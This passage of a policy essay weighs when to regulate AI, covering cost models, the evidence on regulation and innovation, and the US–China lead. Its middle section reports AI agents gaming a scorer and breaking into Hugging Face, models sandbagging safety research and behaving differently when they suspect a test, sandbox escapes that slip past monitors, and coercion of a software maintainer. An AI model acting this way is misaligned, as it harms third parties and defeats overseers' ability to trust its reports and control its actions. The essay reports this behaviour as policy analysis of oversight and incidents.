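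*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from society's. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company can slow down if it privately learns of a danger. Under the paper's assumptions, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

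This gives pacing some theoretical support, but the regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. The model also doesn't determine how high the cap should be for AI.

### A two-period example

A simpler calculation combines these considerations. Suppose a technology is dangerous with probability 0.1. If it is dangerous and no rule is in force in the first period, it causes a one-time loss, L, in that period. A rule prevents the loss and costs 20 per period. By the second period, everyone knows whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, the government will want the rule in force to prevent further harm, whatever it did in the first period. If the technology is safe, the government will want no rule.

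The government has three choices, with these expected costs:

- Waiting costs 0.1 × L for the possible loss, plus 0.1 × 20 for a rule in the second period if the technology is dangerous. The total is 0.1L + 2.
- A repealable rule now costs 20 in the first period, plus 0.1 × 20 in the second, because the government keeps it only if the technology is dangerous. The total is 22.
- An unrepealable rule now costs 20 in both periods, or 40.

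The repealable rule has an expected cost of 22 and waiting has an expected cost of 0.1L + 2, so the rule is better than waiting if L exceeds 200. The unrepealable rule is better than waiting only if L exceeds 380, because its expected cost is 18 higher. That difference is the option value of being able to repeal the rule, since a 90% chance of saving 20 is worth 18.

Now suppose that in 80% of dangerous cases a warning comes early enough for the government to avert the loss. Waiting then costs only 0.1 × 0.2 × L + 2, or 0.02L + 2.

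| Rule adopted now | Beats waiting without warnings if L exceeds | Beats waiting with warnings if L exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repealable | 200 | 1,000 |
| Unrepealable | 380 | 1,900 |

With these numbers, the warning matters more than the power to repeal. The warning multiplies the required loss by five, while losing the power to repeal nearly doubles it. The result also depends heavily on how good warnings are. If they averted the loss in 90% of dangerous cases instead of 80%, both figures in the last column would double.

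The example leaves out several things, and some of them would change the answer a lot:

- An emergency rule has a cost. If the government responds to a warning with a hurried measure that costs 100, waiting costs another 0.08 × 100, or 8. The figures of 1,000 and 1,900 then fall to 600 and 1,500. False alarms would reduce them further.
- A rule may not work. If it prevents only half of the loss, a repealable rule without warnings needs L to exceed 400 instead of 200.
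- Repeal may be uncertain. If the government has an even chance of repealing a rule it no longer needs, the rule costs 31, and L must exceed 290.
- A rule can prevent learning. If evidence comes only from use and the rule stops that use, the government may still not know the truth in the second period. If it keeps the rule until it does, a repealable rule costs 40, the same as an unrepealable one.

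The example also ignores discounting and assumes that all losses can be measured in the same units as the cost of a rule, which is hard to accept for human extinction.

### What each position is betting on

| Position | Main bet |
| --- | --- |
| Wait for demonstrated harm | Warnings come in time, or rules are costly and hard to repeal |
| Disclosure first | A cheap rule makes warnings much better |
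| Triggers agreed in advance | Tests can provide the warning, and a prepared response is faster and cheaper than an improvised one |
| Duties scaled to risk | Officials can tell which uses have a high probability of danger or a large L |
| Approval before release | L is large, warnings after release come too late, and tests can find the danger beforehand |
| Slowing development | L is very large, and extra time makes the technology less dangerous |

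People favour waiting for different reasons. Dean Ball relied mainly on warnings and Jeremy Howard more on the difficulty of repeal, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hope that resilience will reduce L itself. Evidence against one of these reasons may not weaken the others.

In the example, disclosure can be worthwhile even if the possible loss, L, is modest. Suppose a disclosure rule costs 1 per period and raises from 50% to 80% the share of dangerous cases in which a warning averts the loss. The rule saves an expected 0.03L and costs at most 2, so it is worth having if L exceeds about 67, even if nobody can ever repeal it. But a warning averts the loss only if the government can respond, which is why Winter and Bullock would spend so much on that capacity.

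If-then commitments also prepare the response in advance. If a prepared safeguard costs 20 and an improvised one costs 100, preparing it saves 80 in the 8% of cases where a warning comes, or 6.4 on average. A commitment that fails to trigger in time saves nothing, so if-then commitments depend on good tests as much as waiting depends on good warnings.

Scaling duties to risk works only if some uses are more likely to be dangerous than others and officials know which ones. Without warnings, a repealable rule is justified only if L exceeds 200 for a use with a 10% chance of being dangerous, or 20,000 for one with a 0.1% chance. If officials put a dangerous use in the wrong tier, most of the advantage over a uniform rule disappears.

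Pre-release approval is meant to provide the second period's knowledge before the first period's loss can happen. It therefore works only if that knowledge can be gained in the lab, and it burdens safe models as well as dangerous ones. If a harm shows up only in wide use, an approval test will miss it and delay the evidence.

The example holds the probability of danger fixed, so it leaves out part of the case for pacing. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for instance through safety research. If a delay costing 20 cut the probability of a loss of L from 10% to 5%, it would be worthwhile for any L above 400. If safety researchers need the next generation of models to make progress, as Dario Amodei believes they did in 2023, the same delay might not reduce the probability at all.

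## Will the warnings come in time?

In the two-period example, warnings averted the loss in 80% of dangerous cases, but that number was invented. Nobody can yet estimate the real one, because there has been no AI catastrophe whose warning signs people could study. But the events of 2026 show how often danger appears in tests or small incidents, whether anyone notices, and how much time is left to respond.

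### What a clean test result is worth

Tests revealed some dangers early. Anthropic discovered how good Claude Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws while it could still limit the model to a few partners working on defence. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reported that in its tests Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

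Newer models are making this kind of discovery harder. Developers increasingly rely on monitors, usually other AI models that review an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main figures:

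- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.
- When researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning, recent models did so more reliably than older ones, though they still struggled over tens of thousands of words.
- Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

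AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The results show what models can do when someone instructs them to, but not how often they do it in normal use.

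Still, AI systems are quickly becoming harder to monitor. AISI had predicted in May that oversight would probably erode, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some properties were weakening faster than expected. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning, according to The Stack.

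A second problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation. Considering this is different from believing it, and even a model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour, but a small experiment suggests that some models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

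Anthropic's audits found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without those estimates, nobody can correct the audit results for its effect.

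If a model can recognise a safety test, passing it can be much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model always passes their test. If a dangerous model would fail nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If it often recognises the test and fails only two times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%. Evaluators who don't know how often a dangerous model would recognise the test can't tell how much a pass should reassure them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI already disagree about whether newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they know they are being tested.

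*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In the experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked people in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tests of behaviour are therefore better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, which is a problem for any rule that allows a model to be released because it passed.

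Tests of ability have a similar weakness if a model can hide what it can do. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 report found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) then reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The tasks were not tests of dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

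Testers also need access to the models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI. AISI later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but early warnings that depend on a company's goodwill can stop at any time.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest warning of 2026 came from an accident during testing. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

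*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. They already knew how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

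According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data to a public page. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

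OpenAI's timeline shows how much warning it had:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; the security team makes repairs, and testing then resumes |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
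| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and traces the intrusion to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI therefore had about six weeks between the first observed signs and the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI also had a tool for monitoring agents' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the tool's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

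Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now requires reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

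The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary products than about testing. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But developers have to test their most capable models, often with safeguards off, so the conditions that produced the attack will recur.

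METR's investigation also had limits. It focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and excluded the first signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI. Three investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of those transcripts, an agent disguised commands it was running, though on a small scale. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR found that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* (2026), one commenter argued that the law should require independent investigations of serious incidents. Warnings are more useful when outsiders can establish what they mean, and air accident investigators already work without needing an airline's permission.

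### Counting smaller incidents

The attack followed many smaller failures. METR had already documented dozens of cases in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In July, agents in AISI's hacking tests used internet access against real people. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

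The available counts measure different things:

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Misalignment incidents, February–March 2026 | 44 incidents, about 25 of them involving deception |
| AISI | 43 runs of one hacking test | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 runs |
| Anthropic, first search | About 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests | 3 cases of unauthorised access to real systems |
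| Anthropic, widest search | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same 3 cases, a fourth it had found in the meantime, and no others as severe |

METR's figures come from URIBurner's summary of METR's report, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, and AISI's come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody can combine them into a rate, because AISI counted runs of a single test, while METR counted incidents and did not have a total number of runs. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or 700. A rising count may also mean that people are looking harder or using more agents.

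Counts can also be too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts. When Anthropic examined them in August, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. The widest search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would probably miss misbehaviour that left no such signs.

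Small incidents did come first, which supports the view that danger will build up visibly. But they help only if someone recognises them, and the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI also did not act effectively on what its staff saw in May. AISI's own incident interrupted its search for others. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October.

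This pattern may not hold for other dangers. An agent can attempt thousands of small hacks, and most of them will do little damage. Someone who uses a model to make a pathogen may need only one success, and the failed attempts would happen in private.

### How much time a warning leaves

The time available depends partly on how fast models improve. The ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, while the best models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That took eight months. Laws are usually slower:

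| Rule | Period | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | From its rewriting in July 2025 to its start in January 2026 | 6 months |
| The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | From the proposal of the Omnibus in late 2025 to the ban's start in December 2026 | Just over a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | From its signing in December 2025 to its start in January 2027 | 13 months |
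| The EU's duties for general-purpose models | From the first draft of the AI Act in 2021 to their start in August 2025 | About 4 years |

SB 53 looks fast partly because California had already spent a year arguing over SB 1047 and then commissioned a report. A legislature that started in March without that preparation would probably have had no rule in force by November.

ARC-AGI-3 is a rough guide, since it doesn't measure danger. Its designers chose problems that models did poorly on, so scores had a lot of room to rise. A better measure for staged release is how long open-weight models take to catch up, because after that a developer can no longer protect people by restricting its own model. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the 4 to 7 month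 gap applied to Mythos Preview, which its first partners received in April, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. That would give defenders months to prepare, but probably wouldn't be enough time to pass a new law.

Optimists can fairly claim that the warnings arrived and had an effect. Mythos Preview showed what was coming before attackers could easily use it, and the Hugging Face attack did limited damage. OpenAI changed its practices within weeks, and the attack helped persuade Dario Amodei to call for slower development. Dean Ball had predicted that clear evidence would push Congress to act, and some members did at least demand action.

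Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is much more worried. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she notes that the typical publicly known case six months earlier was a single agent altering a test or reading an answer file. By July, hundreds of agents were working together and researching how to falsify their own records. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be capable of maintaining a hidden operation inside an AI company. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and agents trying to fool people might leave fewer traces. She is therefore unsure whether another warning as clear will come before it is too late.

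Cotra also writes that, compared with those earlier cases, the attack seems to her more than halfway to a complete AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, and the six-month estimate concerns only a first step towards a takeover. But her point about hidden behaviour fits AISI's findings and weakens the optimists' case. If models become harder to monitor, the 2026 warning is a poor reason to expect another.

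The record so far suggests that companies can respond in time more easily than governments can. OpenAI acted quickly once its leaders understood what had happened. More than four months after the attack, Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals for frontier models. Even a government with the power to halt the tests could not have acted in the six weeks after late May unless OpenAI had reported what its staff had seen. SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report even the attack itself.

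## What early rules cost innovation and competitiveness

The rule's cost of 20 per period in the two-period example was also an invented number. In Europe and the United States, binding duties for frontier developers are little more than a year old, so most measurements of regulation's cost come from other industries. These studies vary a lot in how well they separate a rule's effect from other influences.

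### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data. It became law in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and 47.2% fewer new apps then entered the store. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that the missing apps included some that people would have wanted. Using an economic model of the market, the paper estimates that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

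These numbers are probably too high. The GDPR covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is, so the study had no clean comparison group of unaffected apps. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a reply to the study, points out that Google began removing outdated apps and improving its review process in 2017. Apple's store had no similar drop, although the GDPR applied there too.

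The law did have some effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, but its results fall far short of showing that the law removed a third of all apps.

The benefits are also uncertain. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, partly because of an existing trend. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared about a million apps from 2017 with a million from 2020 and found that the share containing code linked to at least one tracking company rose slightly, from 88% to 91%.

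Venture capital allows a better comparison, because researchers can set European companies against American ones. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) does this using databases of investment deals. After GDPR took effect, the EU had 26.1% fewer deals a month, and the average deal raised 33.8% less, according to a press release on PR Newswire. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports that the effects were strongest for new, data-related and consumer companies. They were much smaller between the law's passage in 2016 and its start in 2018, so investors seem to have reacted mainly once it took effect.

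Data Catalyst helped fund Wagman's work and promoted the findings. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the study's design has a weakness. If an investor moves a deal from Paris to Boston, the gap between Europe and America grows by two deals, even though Europe lost only one. The study also covers only the short run.

In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead funding rounds for European companies or to fund them alone. Lead investors usually evaluate a company and organise the other backers, so Europe may have lost expertise along with money.

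### French companies just below 50 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on many extra duties under labour law. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, looked at companies on either side of this threshold. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below it. Companies there also respond less to rising demand for their products, presumably because growing would push them over the threshold.

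By one estimate, rules that impose extra duties on companies as they grow reduce innovation across the French economy by a little over 5%, which harms people as much as a 2.2% cut in their consumption would. About four-fifths of this comes from companies innovating less, and the rest from having fewer and smaller companies. The loss is confined to incremental innovation, apparently because companies will accept the extra duties for a breakthrough but not for a small improvement.

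This French study is among the best-designed on regulation and innovation, because companies with 48 and 52 employees are otherwise much alike. It matters for AI because most proposals for frontier models use thresholds to protect small firms, and the study shows that a threshold can shift the burden to firms about to cross it. The size of this effect depends on how the new costs compare with the gains from growing. For an AI company about to pass $500 million in revenue, those gains are probably far larger than the cost of publishing a safety framework. Requiring a licensed verifier or a waiting period would deter growth more.

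### Drug approval

The classic study of approval before sale is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs work, not just that they are safe. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman's simple model, built from earlier years and based mostly on the size of the market, predicted no such fall. He concluded that patients gained little from having fewer ineffective drugs, and that the law cost them about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

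In the same period, the thalidomide disaster also made companies and doctors more cautious, and the easy discoveries may have been running out. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Over the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the United States would have had the same decline as Britain without its stricter rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, compared with the sixfold increase that a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

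Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than the standard itself. In 1992 Congress let the drug regulator charge companies fees, which it used to hire staff and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But in the same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later.

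This suggests that a government should hire evaluators before it requires approval for frontier AI systems. An approval scheme with too few evaluators would produce much of the delay that Peltzman measured, and deadlines meant to shorten that delay could lead to careless approvals.

### When rules help

Regulation can also encourage innovation, for instance by creating demand for a new technology. The best-documented case is the EU's carbon market, which makes large emitters pay for their pollution. The market covers only installations above a certain size, so Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre could compare companies inside it with similar ones outside. They found that the market increased covered companies' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% without reducing their other patenting.

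Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used 4.7 million European patent applications to study innovation after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. They found that innovation in the EU did not fall after any of the three, and that the EU did better than the United States in green technology and AI. The EU's privacy patents fell relative to those of other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. They attribute only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to strict regulation, and most of the rest to factors like industry structure and access to capital.

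Their explanation is that rules work well when they come with funding. The Green Deal had a €1 trillion investment plan and the AI Act had subsidies for chips and research, while the GDPR had nothing comparable. This is plausible, but then the good results may be due to the subsidies rather than the rules.

The study is still weak evidence of the AI Act's effects, because the Act became law in 2024, patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, and the high-risk duties haven't begun. At most, the data show how companies behaved in anticipation of the law. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in frontier AI, because companies keep many of their best methods secret.

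### What the AI laws cost

Estimates of the cost of the EU AI Act differ widely and tend to match the interests of whoever made them. The European Commission, which proposed the law, estimated in 2021 that compliance would cost about €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

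Both estimates relied on the same background study. Its authors protested that the think tank had misused it, since the highest costs applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. The Commission's figure left out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the study put at €193,000–330,000 for a company without one. All these estimates predate the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

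Asking companies directly is not much better. ActuIA describes a survey of 113 European start-ups and 7 venture capital funds about a draft of the Act. The answers alarmed the organisers, but people who expect to pay for a law have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and few respondents could have known what compliance would involve.

California's privacy agency estimated in 2025 that its draft rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. After it narrowed the rules, its estimate dropped to $143 million. The size of the drop shows how much the cost depends on which businesses the rules cover, though an agency under pressure to finish its rules has an interest in a low figure.

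SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover far fewer companies, and leading developers already did much of what these laws require. If a company needed ten more employees to comply, at $500,000 each, the $5 million total would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties under SB 53, and a tiny fraction for OpenAI or Anthropic. The staffing figure is a guess, but even if it is several times too low, the cost would still be small relative to revenue.

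Investment figures are hard to use for testing what these laws do. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. In the European data for 2025, infrastructure took 65% of AI venture capital, and most of that came from investors in a single country. One data-centre financing round can therefore hide a law's effect on hundreds of start-ups. Counting deals, as Jia and colleagues also did, avoids some of this problem.

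Tomić and Dragičević note that Meta and Apple both blamed EU rules when they held back AI products in 2024. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after American ones. But Apple blamed a competition law, so the delay can't be attributed to safety rules.

### Small firms and large developers

The cost of paperwork is mostly fixed, so it burdens small companies most. A quality system that costs €193,000–330,000 to set up would take 10–17% of annual revenue at a company that earns €2 million, and less than 0.1% at one that earns €500 million. This is the strongest economic objection to the high-risk duties in the EU AI Act, which apply to a two-person start-up selling hiring software as well as to a multinational. Exemptions, templates and sandboxes can reduce the cost, but they can't make it proportional to revenue.

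Laws on frontier models mostly avoid this problem because they impose expensive duties on only a few rich companies. Delay hurts these companies more than paperwork does. A report due on release day causes almost no delay, while a 60-day wait for approval would use up a third of a model's commercial life if that life is six months, as John Cochrane estimates.

A law that covers five companies may still indirectly affect many more, including small firms. Thousands of companies build products on frontier models, and a delay to the model also delays them, although most of them could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

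### Whether development moves elsewhere

A rule that applies to everyone who sells in a market gives developers little reason to relocate, since a company in Singapore needs the same approval to sell in Paris as a company in Lyon. The GDPR and most of the EU AI Act work this way. Such a rule is more likely to make companies delay products or withhold them from that market, as Meta and Apple did. Data on where inventors of AI patents work don't show an exodus either. Tomić and Dragičević found a net flow of these inventors from the United States to the EU.

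A limit on training or internal research is different, because a company might escape it by doing the work in another country. American controls on chip exports provide the clearest evidence that computing moves in response to limits. Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips rent them in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An American developer could try something similar to avoid a cap on research, but the move would be harder to hide because the cap would apply to a handful of well-known companies. A law could also cover their computing abroad.

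Users can also switch to models from other countries. On a general index of AI ability, the best open-weight model is Chinese, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best American one is about three months further behind the frontier. If the United States restricted its own open-weight releases, people who wanted a free model could download a Chinese one. American companies would then lose influence, and dangerous models would not become much harder to get.

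### The gap in computing power

The usual argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. How soon it could do so depends partly on computing power, where the American lead is large. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated the buildings' power capacity by measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

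The result was equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, or about 7% of Colossus 2. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000, and the top of it would be about 12% of Colossus 2. Each of the site's chips has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 have about two and a half times the performance of an H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still far short of what Colossus 2 has today.

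One data centre doesn't represent a country's total computing power. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the overall American advantage in computing at about seven to one. The chips China rents also narrow the gap, since they amount to 1 million H100s, nearly as much as Colossus 2 has. But many companies share them, and the United States could try to cut off access.

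The United States may not be able to slow down for years without losing its lead in AI, because a large lead in chips can produce a small lead in models. With one-seventh of America's computing power, China would need almost three years to reach America's present level even if its capacity doubled every year. But AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that American chips are divided among many companies and uses, so a government that put most of its country's chips into one project could partly make up for having fewer. In its scenario, America has five times China's computing power and a lead of only three to six months.

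### How far behind the followers are

The lead in models is much shorter, and its length depends on what is measured. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a public closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a month before, and it grows daily until the next open release because it is counted to the current date.

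The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But when the British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government that worries about cyberattacks therefore has more time than the general index suggests.

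Wang estimates that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months overall. These figures may understate the lead because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

The table shows how much delay these leads would allow. The second column is the share of each lead that a single 60-day stop would use up. The third assumes that American developers work at half speed from now on while Chinese developers continue at the Americans' previous pace.

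| Lead | Used up by a 60-day stop | Time until the lead is gone at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months (general index) | About two-thirds | 6 months |
| 6–7 months (hacking) | About 30% | 12–14 months |
| 6–9 months (Wang's estimate) | 22–33% | 12–18 months |

The assumption in the last column makes the case for pacing look too weak, since slower American progress would probably slow Chinese developers too. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that their lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But the theft of an American model could erase the lead overnight. A careful developer might therefore lose less by spending six weeks on security, as Anthropic is doing, than by hurrying.

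Even by the shortest of these estimates, the United States could delay development by weeks for testing or security and keep its lead. If it slowed down alone for a year or more, it would be betting that the gap in computing power matters more than the gap in models. China has so far criticised the idea of pacing instead of offering to join it. Disclosure rules and audits that run alongside development use up almost none of the lead, so competition with China is a weak argument against them.

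## Can a rule be corrected once it is made?

The burden of a rule also depends on how long it lasts, so the option to repeal it is valuable. Jeremy Howard and others fear that early AI rules would become permanent. Biology and spaceflight are test cases for this fear because American officials in both fields had to make safety decisions before the technology had hurt anyone.

### Recombinant DNA

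In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting a gene out of one organism and joining it to DNA that a bacterium would copy each time it divided. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues warned of the dangers in a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They pointed out that the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with bacteria that cause disease. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

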